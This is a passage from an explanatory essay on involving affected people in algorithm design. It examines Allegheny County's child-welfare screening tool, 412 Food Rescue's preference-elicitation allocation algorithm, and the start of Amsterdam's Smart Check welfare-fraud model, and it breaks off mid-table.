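Elected councillors also have fair reasons not to accept every recommendation. Voters can remove them, unlike the 29 people chosen by lottery, and they must fund an oversight board from the same budget as everything else. They could still respond publicly to each of the 35 recommendations, giving a date for acting on those they accept and a reason for rejecting the others.

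## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Families in Pennsylvania have faced the same difficulty as the jurors in Britain and Brussels, who had to answer the question their organisers gave them. Since August 2016, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* to help decide which families to investigate after someone reports a concern about a child. Researchers have asked parents and social workers about this kind of tool, and many thought it addressed the wrong problem.

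### What the tool predicts

Reports usually come from people such as neighbours and teachers, who call a hotline. State law requires the county to investigate any report of abuse or severe neglect. The county can choose whether to investigate the rest, which NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* describes as neglect cases ranging from inadequate housing to poor hygiene. It received 11,751 of these discretionary reports in 2017.

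The tool gives each discretionary report a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the probability that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The tool therefore predicts what the authorities will do, which is only an indirect sign of what will happen to the child.

The designers built the first version from nearly 77,000 past reports. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), that version used county records from 21 sources, including child protection, jail bookings and publicly funded treatment for addiction and mental illness. The county usually has no record of treatment that parents pay for privately.

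The tool scores every child in the household, and staff receive the highest score. A call screener considers it alongside what the caller said, and a supervisor decides whether to investigate. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home, the screener sees a "high-risk" label and the software selects an investigation by default. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is no investigation. Supervisors regularly override both defaults. Under the tool's first version, supervisors investigated only 61% of the reports whose scores were supposed to make an investigation mandatory. The caseworkers who visit the family never see the score.

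### The county's consultation and ethics review

According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), the county invited proposals in 2014 for tools that would make better use of its data. It had therefore chosen a type of solution before public meetings began. A team from universities in New Zealand and the United States won the contract. In mid-2015 the project settled on scoring children when someone reported suspected maltreatment, rather than every child at birth.

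The county held three early meetings about the project for "key external stakeholders and funders" and three open meetings, to which it invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the ACLU. The department says that feedback from the meetings influenced the project throughout, but it gives no example of a change.

The county also commissioned an ethics review from Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill. It calls the review independent, although both reviewers belonged to the consortium that had won the contract. Dare and Gambrill (2017) argue in *Ethical Analysis* that the county should compare the tool with hotline staff, who already make mistakes, and not with perfection. They also think that a report to the hotline gives the county some reason to examine a family's records without consent, but that a birth does not.

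Dare and Gambrill were more worried about race. Black children in the county were almost three times as likely as white children to have some contact with child welfare, and a tool trained on biased records can repeat the bias. In policing, for example, frequent searches of young Black men lead to arrests that then seem to justify more searches. They thought child welfare was different because a high score leads to a closer look and an offer of help, not to punishment. Their approval depended on staff training, limited access to scores, continued monitoring and enough money for effective services.

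*Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, describes three hours of training that drew on the reviewers' suggestions and covered the tool's meaning and limits. The county also gave scores only to trained staff who needed them and hired two outside evaluators. It dismissed consent as a concern because staff could already see the same data. The review probably improved how staff used the tool, but it didn't change what the tool predicts or give families a say.

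### Three studies with families and workers

In 2018 some of the tool's developers helped run workshops in the United States with Toi Āria, a New Zealand design group. The 83 participants included families with experience of child welfare, agency employees and service providers. The resulting paper, *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019), found that people's distrust of the existing system made them uncomfortable with algorithms. It recommended greater transparency and better communication.

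Better communication may not resolve the distrust. *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020) describes participants' reactions to a scenario in which an agency offered a young mother support such as home visits. Participants approved of the offer, but they felt threatened if the agency mentioned her chance of losing the child, and they opposed any mention of a statistical tool. An agency could respond by giving up the prediction or by continuing to make it without mentioning it.

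In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) asked what would make such a tool fair. They interviewed eight social-work students and four parents, recruited through social media and parents' groups and not selected for having been investigated. Each participant spent about 90 minutes exploring artificial cases based on the county's data, then considered three definitions of fairness for each of five characteristics, including race and the child's age.

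Participants supported equal error rates in 40 of their 60 answers, meaning that the tool should have the same rate of missed dangers for Black and white families, and the same rate of false alarms. They supported rating equal proportions of each group as high risk in 26 answers, and ignoring group membership in 25. They seldom all agreed on whether two particular children deserved the same rating. The exercise was a form of *preference elicitation*, which collects people's choices to guide a system's design. A food charity used the same method for its allocation algorithm. The exercise could make the predictions fairer, but it was based on the assumption that the county should predict removals.

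Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, asked whether agencies should use such tools at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people, without any agency's involvement. Fourteen participants were parents who had been through the system, and 20 had worked or trained in child social work, with some overlap. Two workshops were for parents only, and leaders of a parents' organisation helped run them. Most participants were Black or Latina women in New York or California, so their views can't be taken to represent those of Allegheny County's families.

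Each workshop began with ten minutes on how predictive tools work. Participants then spent an hour discussing the tools and an ideal system for protecting children, and 20 minutes devising changes. Of the 32 who answered a survey question about current tools, 19 disagreed that the tools would improve outcomes, eight were neutral and five agreed.

Several parents had experienced investigations as punishment. One described investigators stripping a child and searching the kitchen cabinets. Another had called a domestic-violence hotline for help, and the agency then investigated her and removed her child. These accounts weaken Dare and Gambrill's contrast with policing, because a false alarm can do serious harm if the investigation feels like a police search.

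### What participants proposed instead

Parents and workers suggested many alternatives to predicting which families are risky.

| Proposal | Who raised it | What they saw as the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Give families the money that agencies spend on predictive tools | Parents, agency staff and others | Families lack housing and other basic needs |
| Use the data to judge agencies, caseworkers, foster homes and the people who make reports | Parents, agency staff and others | Nobody measures the harm the system does |
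| Collect strategies from families who have successfully challenged an agency | Mainly parents | Parents struggle to defend themselves |
| Build a tool that tells teachers and other professionals when a family needs a service and not a report | Two agency employees | Too many families enter the system |
| Reduce caseloads, improve training and pay, and make decisions in teams | Parents, agency staff and others | Tired or inexperienced staff make poor decisions |
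| Involve families in decisions about policy and technology | Parents, agency staff and others | Decision-makers don't know families' lives |

One participant, who had grown up in foster care and now ran a private agency, argued that if a family had six past cases, the system had failed to help them six times. On this view, a record that raises a family's risk score should count against the child-welfare system instead.

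The proposal to redirect money is less persuasive if it covers only the tool. Allegheny County spent $1,185,424 developing and evaluating the tool's first version, or about $100 for each discretionary report it received in 2017, which is too little to house many families. But one caseworker pointed to a larger imbalance between welfare and foster care payments, saying that a mother on welfare in California with one or a few children might receive $300 to $400 a month, while a foster parent in the caseworker's county received at least $1,000. Some of the money that agencies spend after removing a child might have helped the parents keep the child.

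Some participants would have used predictions to offer families childcare or housing, but others feared that accepting help would expose them to more surveillance. Four child-welfare workers in one workshop favoured abolishing the whole system, while several parents who were very critical of it preferred to shrink and reform it.

### Is the tool better than unaided staff?

The county defends the tool first by pointing to the decisions staff made without it. NCJA quotes Erin Dalton, the department's director, as saying that nobody should have to make about 15,000 of these decisions a year with such imperfect information. Before 2016, staff investigated 48% of the cases the tool would have rated lowest, and only 1% of those investigations led to a child being removed from home within two years. Staff also dismissed one in four of the cases the tool would have rated highest. When they did investigate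 cases in that group, about half of the children entered foster care.

Critics object that a tool that predicts removals well may only be predicting how the child-welfare system usually acts. The county replies that a judge decides on removals and that parents have lawyers. It also checked scores against hospital records. Among children with the top score, 0.65% had a hospital visit or stay for self-harm, compared with 0.03% of those with the lowest. So the scores contain some information about harm, though more than 99% of the top-scoring children had no such record.

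The evidence on race is more favourable than many participants expected. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using reports the tool does not affect as a control group. Among the highest-risk cases, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Among investigated children, the gap in removal rates fell from 4.3 to 1.2 points. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool, but a Stanford University team the county hired to evaluate it also found a smaller racial gap in how often the county opened a case after investigating.

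That gap narrowed partly because the county opened more cases on white children. This is an improvement if those children needed help, but parents who regard a case as a harm would say that the county had spread the harm more evenly. The Stanford team also found that, with the tool, the county investigated more children who needed further action without increasing its overall rate of investigation. But the team found no sign that individual screeners became more consistent, or that families whom staff chose not to investigate were any less likely to be reported again.

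The best evidence on how these tools affect children comes from a randomised trial of a similar tool that Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran in Larimer County, Colorado. According to the department's summary, the tool reduced the gap between Black and white children in hospital stays for injuries by 56%, though the gap could narrow without fewer children being hurt.

Staff don't follow the scores blindly. During the first year in Allegheny County, a fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores, but screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than the ones they saw, so they must have been using other information. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they noticed very high or low scores, ignored those in the middle and seldom changed their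 decisions to match the scores. This makes it less likely that the algorithm will in effect make the decisions, but it also limits how much better predictions can help.

The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the Allegheny tool, argues that design choices can work as policy decisions. One such choice is to show staff the highest score in the household, which gives a family with five children five chances to reach the threshold. The ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* warns that people may then accept unequal results as scientific fact.

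The county compares the tool with the same staff making the same decision without it. Many participants instead compared it with a system that investigates fewer families and gives them more help. The county could be right about its own comparison and still not answer the parents, because no measurement of the tool's accuracy can settle which system the county should have.

### What became of the proposals

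In its 2024 review of the research, the department wrote that the concerns in Stapleton and colleagues' study "did not appear justified". It pointed out that the researchers had not shown participants the evidence on racial gaps, and that some comments were about child welfare in general. The first point is fair, and better-informed participants might have judged the tool less harshly. But wanting direct payments or a share in decisions is a preference, and better statistics would not correct it.

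The department planned more training for screeners, feedback on their overrides, a clearer display of the scores, and studies of the effects on child safety. Participants had also asked for evaluations and better training, but they wanted training instead of risk scores, whereas the department planned to teach screeners how its tool works. In autumn 2026, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described the tool as in use. It now describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of "harm" within two years, which is broader and more alarming than the target given in the 2024 paper, removal by a judge. There is no sign that the county has adopted any of the proposals to replace risk prediction.

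None of the four kinds of change has been traced to families' participation. Stapleton and colleagues surveyed people before and after the workshops and found no significant change in their views, but didn't test what anyone had learned. The county redesigned the tool in 2018, mainly because some data sources were unstable and one of its two predictions was a poor guide to serious abuse. If the narrower racial gaps have improved children's lives, that is due to the tool and the staff who use it. Screeners have had slightly more influence than parents, since the county says their input helped shape its rules for using scores, but some told researchers that managers discounted their feedback.

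Stapleton and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off in working without an agency. They could ask whether the tools should exist, but no agency had any reason to listen. Brown and colleagues worked with an agency and had a better chance of influencing it, but asked about narrower design choices. Parents and teachers in St Paul, Minnesota, did not need either kind of study to block an algorithm for identifying children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system. They organised against it. Similarly, welfare claimants' representatives in Amsterdam told their city to stop a fraud algorithm altogether.

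### Drawing the problem before choosing a tool

An agency could involve families in defining the problem by using the method proposed in *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020). The paper's example of what can go wrong is an American health-care algorithm whose designers wanted to find the sickest patients and used past spending to measure need. Black patients had less access to care and so had spent less, which made them look healthier than they were. Martin and colleagues think Black patients could probably have spotted the mistake if they had taken part at the start.

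In *community-based system dynamics*, people who live with a problem map its causes together and learn the method well enough to use it without the experts. They often begin with a *causal loop diagram*, which uses arrows to show how one thing affects another. A plus sign on an arrow means that when the first thing rises, the second rises too, while a minus sign means that the second falls. If a chain of arrows returns to its starting point, it forms a loop. The loop reinforces change if it has no minus signs or an even number of them, and if it has an odd number, it is a balancing loop, which counteracts change.

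Suppose a county brings together parents, hotline staff and a teacher before buying any screening tool. They ask why the same families keep returning to the child-welfare system. They write each factor that can rise or fall on a card, then argue about where to draw arrows showing how one factor affects another.

| Arrow | Sign | Reason a member gives |
|---|---|---|
| Reports → investigations | + | Staff have more cases to look into |
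| Investigations → recorded risk | + | Each visit adds to the family's file |
| Recorded risk → investigations | + | A thicker file means a higher score next time |
| Investigations → requests for help | − | Parents fear that asking will bring another visit |
| Requests for help → crises | − | Early help with rent or childcare prevents some crises |
| Crises → reports | + | Teachers notice when a family is struggling |
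| Investigations → crises | − | A good caseworker arranges support |

The hotline staff describe a balancing loop in which investigations bring support, which prevents crises and so reduces reports. The parents describe a loop in which investigations frighten families out of asking for help, so crises and reports increase, and more investigations follow. This second loop has two minus signs, so it reinforces itself. Both groups can be right, and the county needs to know which effect is stronger.

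Investigations and recorded risk also form a shorter loop, in which past investigations lead to more investigations. The group tests it with two hypothetical districts where children are equally safe, but one produces 100 reports a year and the other 50. In the first year, staff investigate 40% of reports in each district, or 40 reports in the first and 20 in the second. If every two investigations on file raise the next year's investigation rate by one percentage point, the rates rise to 60% and 50%, and staff investigate 60 reports in the first district and 25 in the second. The difference grows from 20 investigations to 35, although neither the number of reports nor the danger to children has changed.

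The diagram is a set of guesses, so the group has to check it against the facts. In the real Allegheny County, earlier reports do affect the score, even if investigators found nothing. But the state requires the county to delete unfounded reports after a year and 120 days, which weakens the loop, and the share of reports that staff investigated rose by less than one percentage point in the tool's first year. A runaway increase across the county is therefore unlikely, though particular families could still be caught in the loop.

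A group that had drawn this diagram might ask the county for a trial instead of a risk score. The county would offer rent support to a randomly chosen half of the families in minor cases, without opening an investigation, and count the new reports about each half a year later.

No one knows whether the method would change what an agency builds. Martin and colleagues cite its use in fields such as mental health, food supply and maternal care, but report no AI system that it altered. The agency can also ignore the diagram. The group can influence the design only if it meets before the agency invites bids, which in Allegheny County would have meant 2014 at the latest.

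## A food charity's allocation algorithm

The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue collects food that shops and canteens would otherwise throw away. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes the use of preference elicitation to build an allocation algorithm with the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. Some of the people affected by the algorithm set its weights, whereas nothing that families in Allegheny County told researchers about the screening tool became part of its formula. The project was an early attempt to turn people's choices directly into a working formula, without a designer having to interpret their opinions.

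### The choice behind each delivery

A donor with food about to expire calls the charity. An employee called a dispatcher picks an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and posts the trip on an app where volunteers sign up to drive. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. Dispatchers in a hurry tended to think of organisations they had dealt with recently, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would reduce the work and spread the food more fairly.

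The charity first had to decide what "fairly" meant. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest organisation keeps drives short but favours richer neighbourhoods. Sending it where people need it most can mean longer drives, which the charity has to find volunteers willing to make. Records can show how far away a pantry is, but they can't determine how many extra minutes of driving are justified to serve a poorer neighbourhood.

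### Who took part and who chose the factors

The study had 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one. Three were the charity's staff, eight worked for recipient organisations (one of them an animal shelter), six were volunteers and six worked for donors. The researchers met them individually over a year and paid them $10 an hour. Fifteen completed every session. All but one were white. Among the 16 who answered a survey about themselves, the average household income was $65,700.

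None of the people who ate the food built a model. Lee and colleagues explain that these people, the recipient organisations' clients, seldom know where the food comes from, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) lists the study among the AI projects that openly state whom they did not recruit. Stating the omission is better than not mentioning it, but the study still left out the people with most at stake.

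The researchers took the factors for the algorithm from their earlier study of what people connected with the charity considered fair, Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*. That study did include interviews with clients. The researchers kept the factors that people had mentioned most often and for which reliable data existed, which left eight:

- the volunteer's travel time
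- the number of people the organisation serves
- access to fresh food in its clients' neighbourhood
- household income there
- the poverty rate there
- the number of weeks since its last donation
- its total donations over three months
- the type of food

People had also mentioned how quickly an organisation can hand food out, but this did not make the final list. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation because these might suggest the clients' race, sex or age and so invite prejudiced answers.

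### From choices to a formula

In the first session, each participant spent an hour comparing 40 to 50 pairs of hypothetical organisations, which a program generated at random. The participant thought aloud while choosing which organisation in each pair should get the donation. For example, one might serve 50 people in a district with 40% poverty, half an hour away, and the other 300 people in a district with 10% poverty, ten minutes away.

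The researchers then looked for a formula that reproduced each person's choices. They assumed that every organisation has a *utility* for the person judging it, a number for how good a recipient it seems, and that this number is a weighted sum of the factors:

utility of x = (weight 1 × factor 1 of x) + (weight 2 × factor 2 of x) + …

People aren't perfectly consistent, so the model adds some random variation to each utility every time a person makes a choice. In the version the researchers used, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the variation follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve. In a lecture on the study, Procaccia (2026), one of its authors, sets the variance of each utility at one half. The difference between two utilities then has a variance of one, which gives a simple formula:

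probability of preferring x to y = Φ(utility of x − utility of y)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. If the two utilities are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 0.2 raises it to 58%, and a difference of 2 to 98%.

A computer searches for the weights that make the person's answers most probable. If a volunteer keeps choosing poorer districts even when the drive is long, the weight on poverty rises relative to that on travel time. The researchers also tried more complicated methods, including neural networks, but the weighted sum predicted people's choices best. For people who thought the type of food mattered, the researchers fitted one formula for common donations such as bread and another for less common ones such as meat.

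Random pairs are easy to produce, but many reveal little about a person's priorities. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) compares random questions with ones an algorithm selects, in an online study of which COVID-19 patients should have priority.

### Checking and correcting the model

In the second session, 15 participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor, then tried the rules on a few pairs and adjusted them. One volunteer noticed that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not matter. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons so that the computer could update its formula.

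For the third session, participants judged 50 new pairs. A researcher showed each participant graphs of the model the computer had learned and the one the participant had written, without saying which was which. Together they went through every pair on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's choice. According to *WeBuildAI*, ten of the 15 participants then picked the learned model as the better match for their views, and five picked their own rules.

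Among the 14 people with test results, the learned models matched 83% of choices on average, and the written rules matched 78%. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 94% for one pantry employee to 56% for one volunteer, little better than chance. That volunteer chose her written rules, which matched 80%. Another participant, who ran a shelter and pantry, also chose his written rules, even though the learned model had predicted his answers much better. He thought policy should follow from principles and distrusted his case-by-case answers.

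One member of the charity's staff produced two quite different models. When she wrote rules, she put poverty and income first, but comparing pairs reminded her of daily operations, so she gave more weight to travel time. She chose the second model because she thought it reflected what mattered most in practice. Her case suggests that the way people are asked for their preferences partly shapes the preferences they give, so showing them the result is an important safeguard. The final algorithm included the learned models of eight participants who had dropped out before this stage and never checked them.

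### Combining the models

When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks all the eligible organisations, and its ranking counts as that person's vote. Procaccia calls this *virtual democracy*. The researchers combined the rankings with the *Borda count*, a voting rule that awards points by position. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none.

A simplified, hypothetical example has three participants and two factors, poverty and driving time. For a volunteer, every ten percentage points of poverty add 0.4 to an organisation's utility, and every ten minutes of driving subtract 0.3. The figures are 0.1 and 0.4 for a dispatcher, and 0.3 and 0.35 for a charity worker. The volunteer's utility for a pantry with 50% poverty, 40 minutes away, is therefore (5 × 0.4) − (4 × 0.3) = 0.8.

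| Organisation | Poverty rate | Drive | Volunteer's utility (points) | Dispatcher's utility (points) | Charity worker's utility (points) | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry | 50% | 40 minutes | 0.8 (2) | −1.1 (0) | 0.1 (1) | 3 |
| Shelter | 30% | 20 minutes | 0.6 (1) | −0.5 (1) | 0.2 (2) | **4** |
| Youth club | 10% | 10 minutes | 0.1 (0) | −0.3 (2) | −0.05 (0) | 2 |

Each participant has a different favourite, and the shelter wins because nobody ranks it last. The volunteer's model scores the pantry only 0.2 higher than the shelter, so she would choose the shelter about 42% of the time if someone asked her directly. Under the Borda count, her ranking gives the pantry one more point than the shelter, regardless of the gap in their scores.

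The real votes were weighted by group. All but one of the participants who discussed the question thought that a group's influence should depend on its role. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Nearly all of them, including the donors, gave donors the smallest or joint smallest share, because donors play no further part once the food has left. Each group's votes were split evenly among its members, so each of the three staff models counted for about 15 votes out of 100 and each of the eight recipient models for three. If the dispatcher, the charity worker and the volunteer in the example had their groups' shares, the shelter would still win with 113 points, but the youth club would move up to second with 92 and the pantry would drop to last with 62.

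The researchers chose the Borda count partly because it works well even when the models make mistakes. Procaccia explains that if two options' true scores are far enough apart, errors in the individual rankings are unlikely to reverse their order. Errors can still reverse the order of options whose scores are close.

The algorithm gives the dispatcher a list of twelve organisations, showing how each group's models ranked them, and the dispatcher decides where to send the food. Almost all the participants liked this arrangement. A staff member pointed out that a computer would never know that people at one organisation love peaches and bake them into pies.

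### A test on old records

In a test that did not affect any deliveries, the researchers ran the algorithm on the charity's records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared its first choices with what dispatchers had done.

| Measure | Dispatchers' decisions | Algorithm in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
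| Gini index of donations (0 is perfectly equal, 100 means one organisation gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income where the food went | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The half of the organisations that received the least got about 5% of all donations when dispatchers allocated them and about 20% when the algorithm did. Picking organisations at random spread the food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, so this improvement is less impressive than it looks. The algorithm also sent food to poorer areas while shortening the drives, which is more surprising because the charity had feared having to choose between the two.

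The comparison probably overstates the algorithm's advantage. The simulation excluded organisations that were closed or did not take that type of food, but otherwise assumed that the chosen organisation would accept the donation. A real dispatcher also has to deal with unanswered phones, full refrigerators and trips that no volunteer wants. The researchers also did not compare their algorithm with one whose weights a single analyst had set. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from using any consistent formula rather than from asking 23 people what should go into it.

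### What participants thought of it

All the participants interviewed said that the process made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer or more trustworthy. Eight came to see the charity more positively or sympathetically, some because they had learned how hard the choices were. Four felt more motivated to work with it. None had a background in programming, and they felt they better understood what an algorithm was. A volunteer who had doubted that an algorithm could be useful ended up trusting it "wholeheartedly".

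These interviews are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers who conducted them had built the algorithm and had been meeting the participants for up to a year. One donor said he thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. Greater sympathy for the charity is also little evidence of whether participants gained any power, since its managers would welcome that sympathy even if they never used the algorithm.

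One volunteer, by contrast, came to trust the charity less. She had given most weight to food access, income and poverty, and saw from the graphs that the staff had not. She still trusted the algorithm because many people had built it. Her reaction may have been better informed than the others', since she had learned something true about the organisation.

The staff, too, learned from their models that some of them favoured medium-sized organisations and others large ones, although they all thought they were carrying out the same mission. They had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives. When one employee saw the volunteers' models, she wondered whether the charity had been listening only to those who complained.

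### What the charity uses now

Lee and colleagues planned to deploy the system next, but there seems to be no report that the charity used the 23 models' votes to allocate real donations. In October 2023, Food Rescue Hero, which makes the software that 412 Food Rescue uses, was still developing a way to recommend recipients. It released one widely in 2024, called Suggested Nonprofits.

Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* credits research with Min Kyung Lee, the lead author of *WeBuildAI*, for identifying the information the tool needed. The tool first removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food. It then ranks the others, moving up those that are close to the donor or have not received anything for a while, but the dispatcher still decides. The description doesn't mention models of individual people or voting.

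It also leaves out figures on food insecurity, because they do not cover everywhere the software is used. The result resembles the staff's 2019 models more than the combined model, since the staff gave most weight to travel time and the last donation. The volunteer who wanted poverty to count for more would have reason to be disappointed. Food Rescue Hero says it would like to add food insecurity once better data exist, though the 2019 models used neighbourhood poverty rates and incomes instead.

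The tool may still have helped. Food Rescue Hero (2024) reported that more food was going to organisations that had previously received little. Ridge, in *People Over Algorithms*, adds that deliveries to the quarter of sites that had received the fewest have since doubled. But some of these sites would probably have received more anyway, because a very quiet few months are often followed by busier ones. An experiment could separate the tool's effect from this natural variation. VolunteerMatch, a website that connects volunteers with charities, ran one on a new ranking in two regions. The share of its opportunities that attracted at least one response rose by 8%, with no significant fall in the total number of matches, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Using Data Science to Get Food and Volunteers Where They’re Needed Most*. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer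 Engagement System for Food Security* reports a randomised trial at 412 Food Rescue, but that trial tested which volunteers to notify, not which organisations should get the food.

The study shows the first of the four kinds of change, change in the participants, mostly through what they said about themselves. It also shows a change in design, but only in the prototype, whose weights came from the participants. The research influenced the tool now in use, though nobody has traced any of that tool's rules to a participant's choices. The charity had already decided that it wanted an algorithm before the study began. Nobody knows whether anyone eats better as a result, because the figures cover only deliveries to organisations.

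### When people dislike every option

Preference elicitation lets people choose between options, but someone else usually decides what the options are. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) use San Francisco's public schools to show how much this can matter. From 2011, families ranked the schools they wanted, and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy as many of their preferences as possible. The school district hoped this would make schools more diverse and access more equal. In 2018 its board voted to replace the system after finding that schools were still segregated.

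The algorithm could not have solved this problem even by giving every child their first choice, because the choices followed racial and economic lines. Parents had 72 elementary schools to research, which favoured those with time to visit them. Better-off white parents often wanted the same few schools that their friends recommended. Families without a car could not realistically choose a school across the city if no bus went there. A council of African American parents wanted good schools in their own neighbourhoods, but parents could not express that by listing existing schools.

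The participants in Pittsburgh faced a milder version of the same problem. They could say which organisation should get a carload of bread, but not that the charity should ask donors for less bread and more meat, or deliver to people who can't reach a pantry. In *Envisioning Communities*, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) add that people's preferences depend on their circumstances and might change if these improved. They also object to judging a policy by adding up its benefits, because a large total can hide serious losses for a minority. The Borda count, which adds up rankings, has a similar weakness. In the worked example, the pantry in the poorest district loses to a compromise, and the count doesn't measure how hungry its clients are.

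Robertson and Salehi think that collecting preferences can still build trust where people have fairly equal power and resources, and they cite the Pittsburgh study in support. That seems right for the volunteers, donors and charity staff, who mostly wanted similar things. It would be harder to say of the clients, who did not take part. People can vote on an algorithm's settings as well as its results, as the participants did when they weighed poverty against distance, but only using the factors on the list. If they think the whole problem is wrongly defined, they need a method such as the causal diagrams proposed for child welfare.

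### Whether a model can replace discussion

A model also omits the reasons for a choice. Two people may both favour a small pantry, one because large organisations have other suppliers and the other because she knows the manager. Their models could be identical, but people discussing the choice would probably treat the two reasons very differently. The participants in Pittsburgh explained their choices aloud, but only to the researchers. Just five of them attended the one workshop where people from different groups could discuss each other's models.

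In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues call such models "algorithmic proxies" and warn that they record a person's values only at one moment. A researcher who had built a system for allocating resources told them that many people's priorities changed during the process. Some first thought about their own access to resources and later started to care about poverty, which made modelling them like "trying to hit a moving target". This is partly a success, because the questions made people think, but it also means that a model may misrepresent a person a few months after it is fitted.

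The same researcher gave the best practical argument for using models. People can't vote 100 times a day, and the charity may have only about a minute to make each allocation. The alternative is usually a dispatcher deciding alone, so even a somewhat outdated model of 23 people may represent more points of view. Lee and colleagues also suggest letting people join or update their models at any time. They doubt that anyone could gain much by giving dishonest answers, because each model affects many unpredictable decisions. A pantry in a very poor district would benefit only a little if its employee exaggerated the importance of poverty, because she would have just three votes out of 100.

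This argument applies better to the daily decisions than to the rules behind them. A charity can set aside an afternoon every few months to discuss whether the algorithm gives enough weight to poverty, and it needs a way to hear complaints in between. 412 Food Rescue has worked with researchers on *RescueLens* (2025), a tool that uses a language model to sort volunteers' feedback, but this does not give a say to the people who eat the food. Organisers who ask the public to vote on rules for chatbots also have to decide how often to ask again.

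The models could improve such a discussion by giving people a concrete starting point for talking about their differences, as Lee and colleagues propose. The staff's discovery that they disagreed about which organisations to favour suggests that this can work. Simulations could also help people test a proposed rule before adopting it. In 2014 Matt Kasman, a doctoral student, showed San Francisco school officials simulations of a plan to give local children priority over children from areas with poorly performing schools. The simulations indicated that the plan would make access to good schools less equal, and the officials rejected it. The food charity could run similar simulations for a group that included pantry clients, showing who would receive more and who less if poverty counted for twice as much.

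## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud algorithm

Like 412 Food Rescue, Amsterdam's welfare department decided that it wanted an algorithm before it asked anyone how the algorithm should work. It built *Smart Check* (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) to pick out social assistance applications that needed investigating. The benefit recipients and advocates it consulted told it to stop, but the city changed the design instead, tried the algorithm on real applicants in 2023, and ended the project that November.

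### What the city wanted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for social assistance, a caseworker reads the application and passes anything suspicious to an investigator. The investigator can ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the home unannounced. The applicant may have to wait for money during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The article came from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

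The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and estimated that up to 125 residents would avoid debt collection, which people can face when they have to repay excess benefits.

Officials had the national childcare benefits scandal in mind. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in these benefits, and over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam therefore chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a model that calculates its score mainly by adding up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see which characteristics raised the score.

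The final version used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier applications for benefits. The team left out gender and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can reveal a lot about ethnicity. The algorithm flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, an AI researcher at the University of Amsterdam whose lab the city consulted, pointed out that it could therefore pick up investigators' past biases. The city also admitted that deciding which old cases had been worth investigating was partly subjective.

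### Four measures of fairness

The team had to decide what treating groups equally would mean. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results on four common measures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
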